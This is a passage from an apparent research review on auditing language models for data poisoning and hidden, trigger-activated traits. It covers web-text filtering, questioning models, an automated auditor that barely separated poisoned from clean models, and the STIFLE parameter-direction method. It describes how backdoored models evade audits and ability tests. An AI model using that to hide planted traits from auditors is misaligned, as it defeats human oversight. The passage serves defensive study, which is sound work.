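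For web text, Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. The last two would also penalise legitimate forums, and the paper does not measure how much good text any of these rules would lose.

Auditors can question a trained model or examine its parameters. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" raised suspicion in every test of a model with the pro-Reagan preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. Ordinary ability tests cannot replace these audits, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models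 scored about as well as clean ones.

The attacker's choice of data can make an audit easier. In *SilentCall*, models showed the backdoor behaviour even without the trigger unless there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes an audit for poison tied to a whole task, which has no trigger to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for hidden traits in the parameters. Their method, STIFLE, takes several datasets written by the same suspect model, fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each, and records how the parameters change. A hidden trait should change them in nearly the same way every time, while the skills needed for different tasks vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait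 is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose the trait moves the parameters by 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill moves them by 5 units on average with a variance of 4. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the trait dominates the estimate even though its average effect is smaller.

The auditor can then exaggerate the model's change in that direction to see what the trait is, or remove the change to suppress the trait. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this revealed hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. The auditor doesn't need to know what trait to look for, but does need several varied datasets from the same source and a fine-tuning run for each. The calculation returns a direction even when no trait exists, so somebody still has to examine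 the model's behaviour to decide whether anything is wrong.
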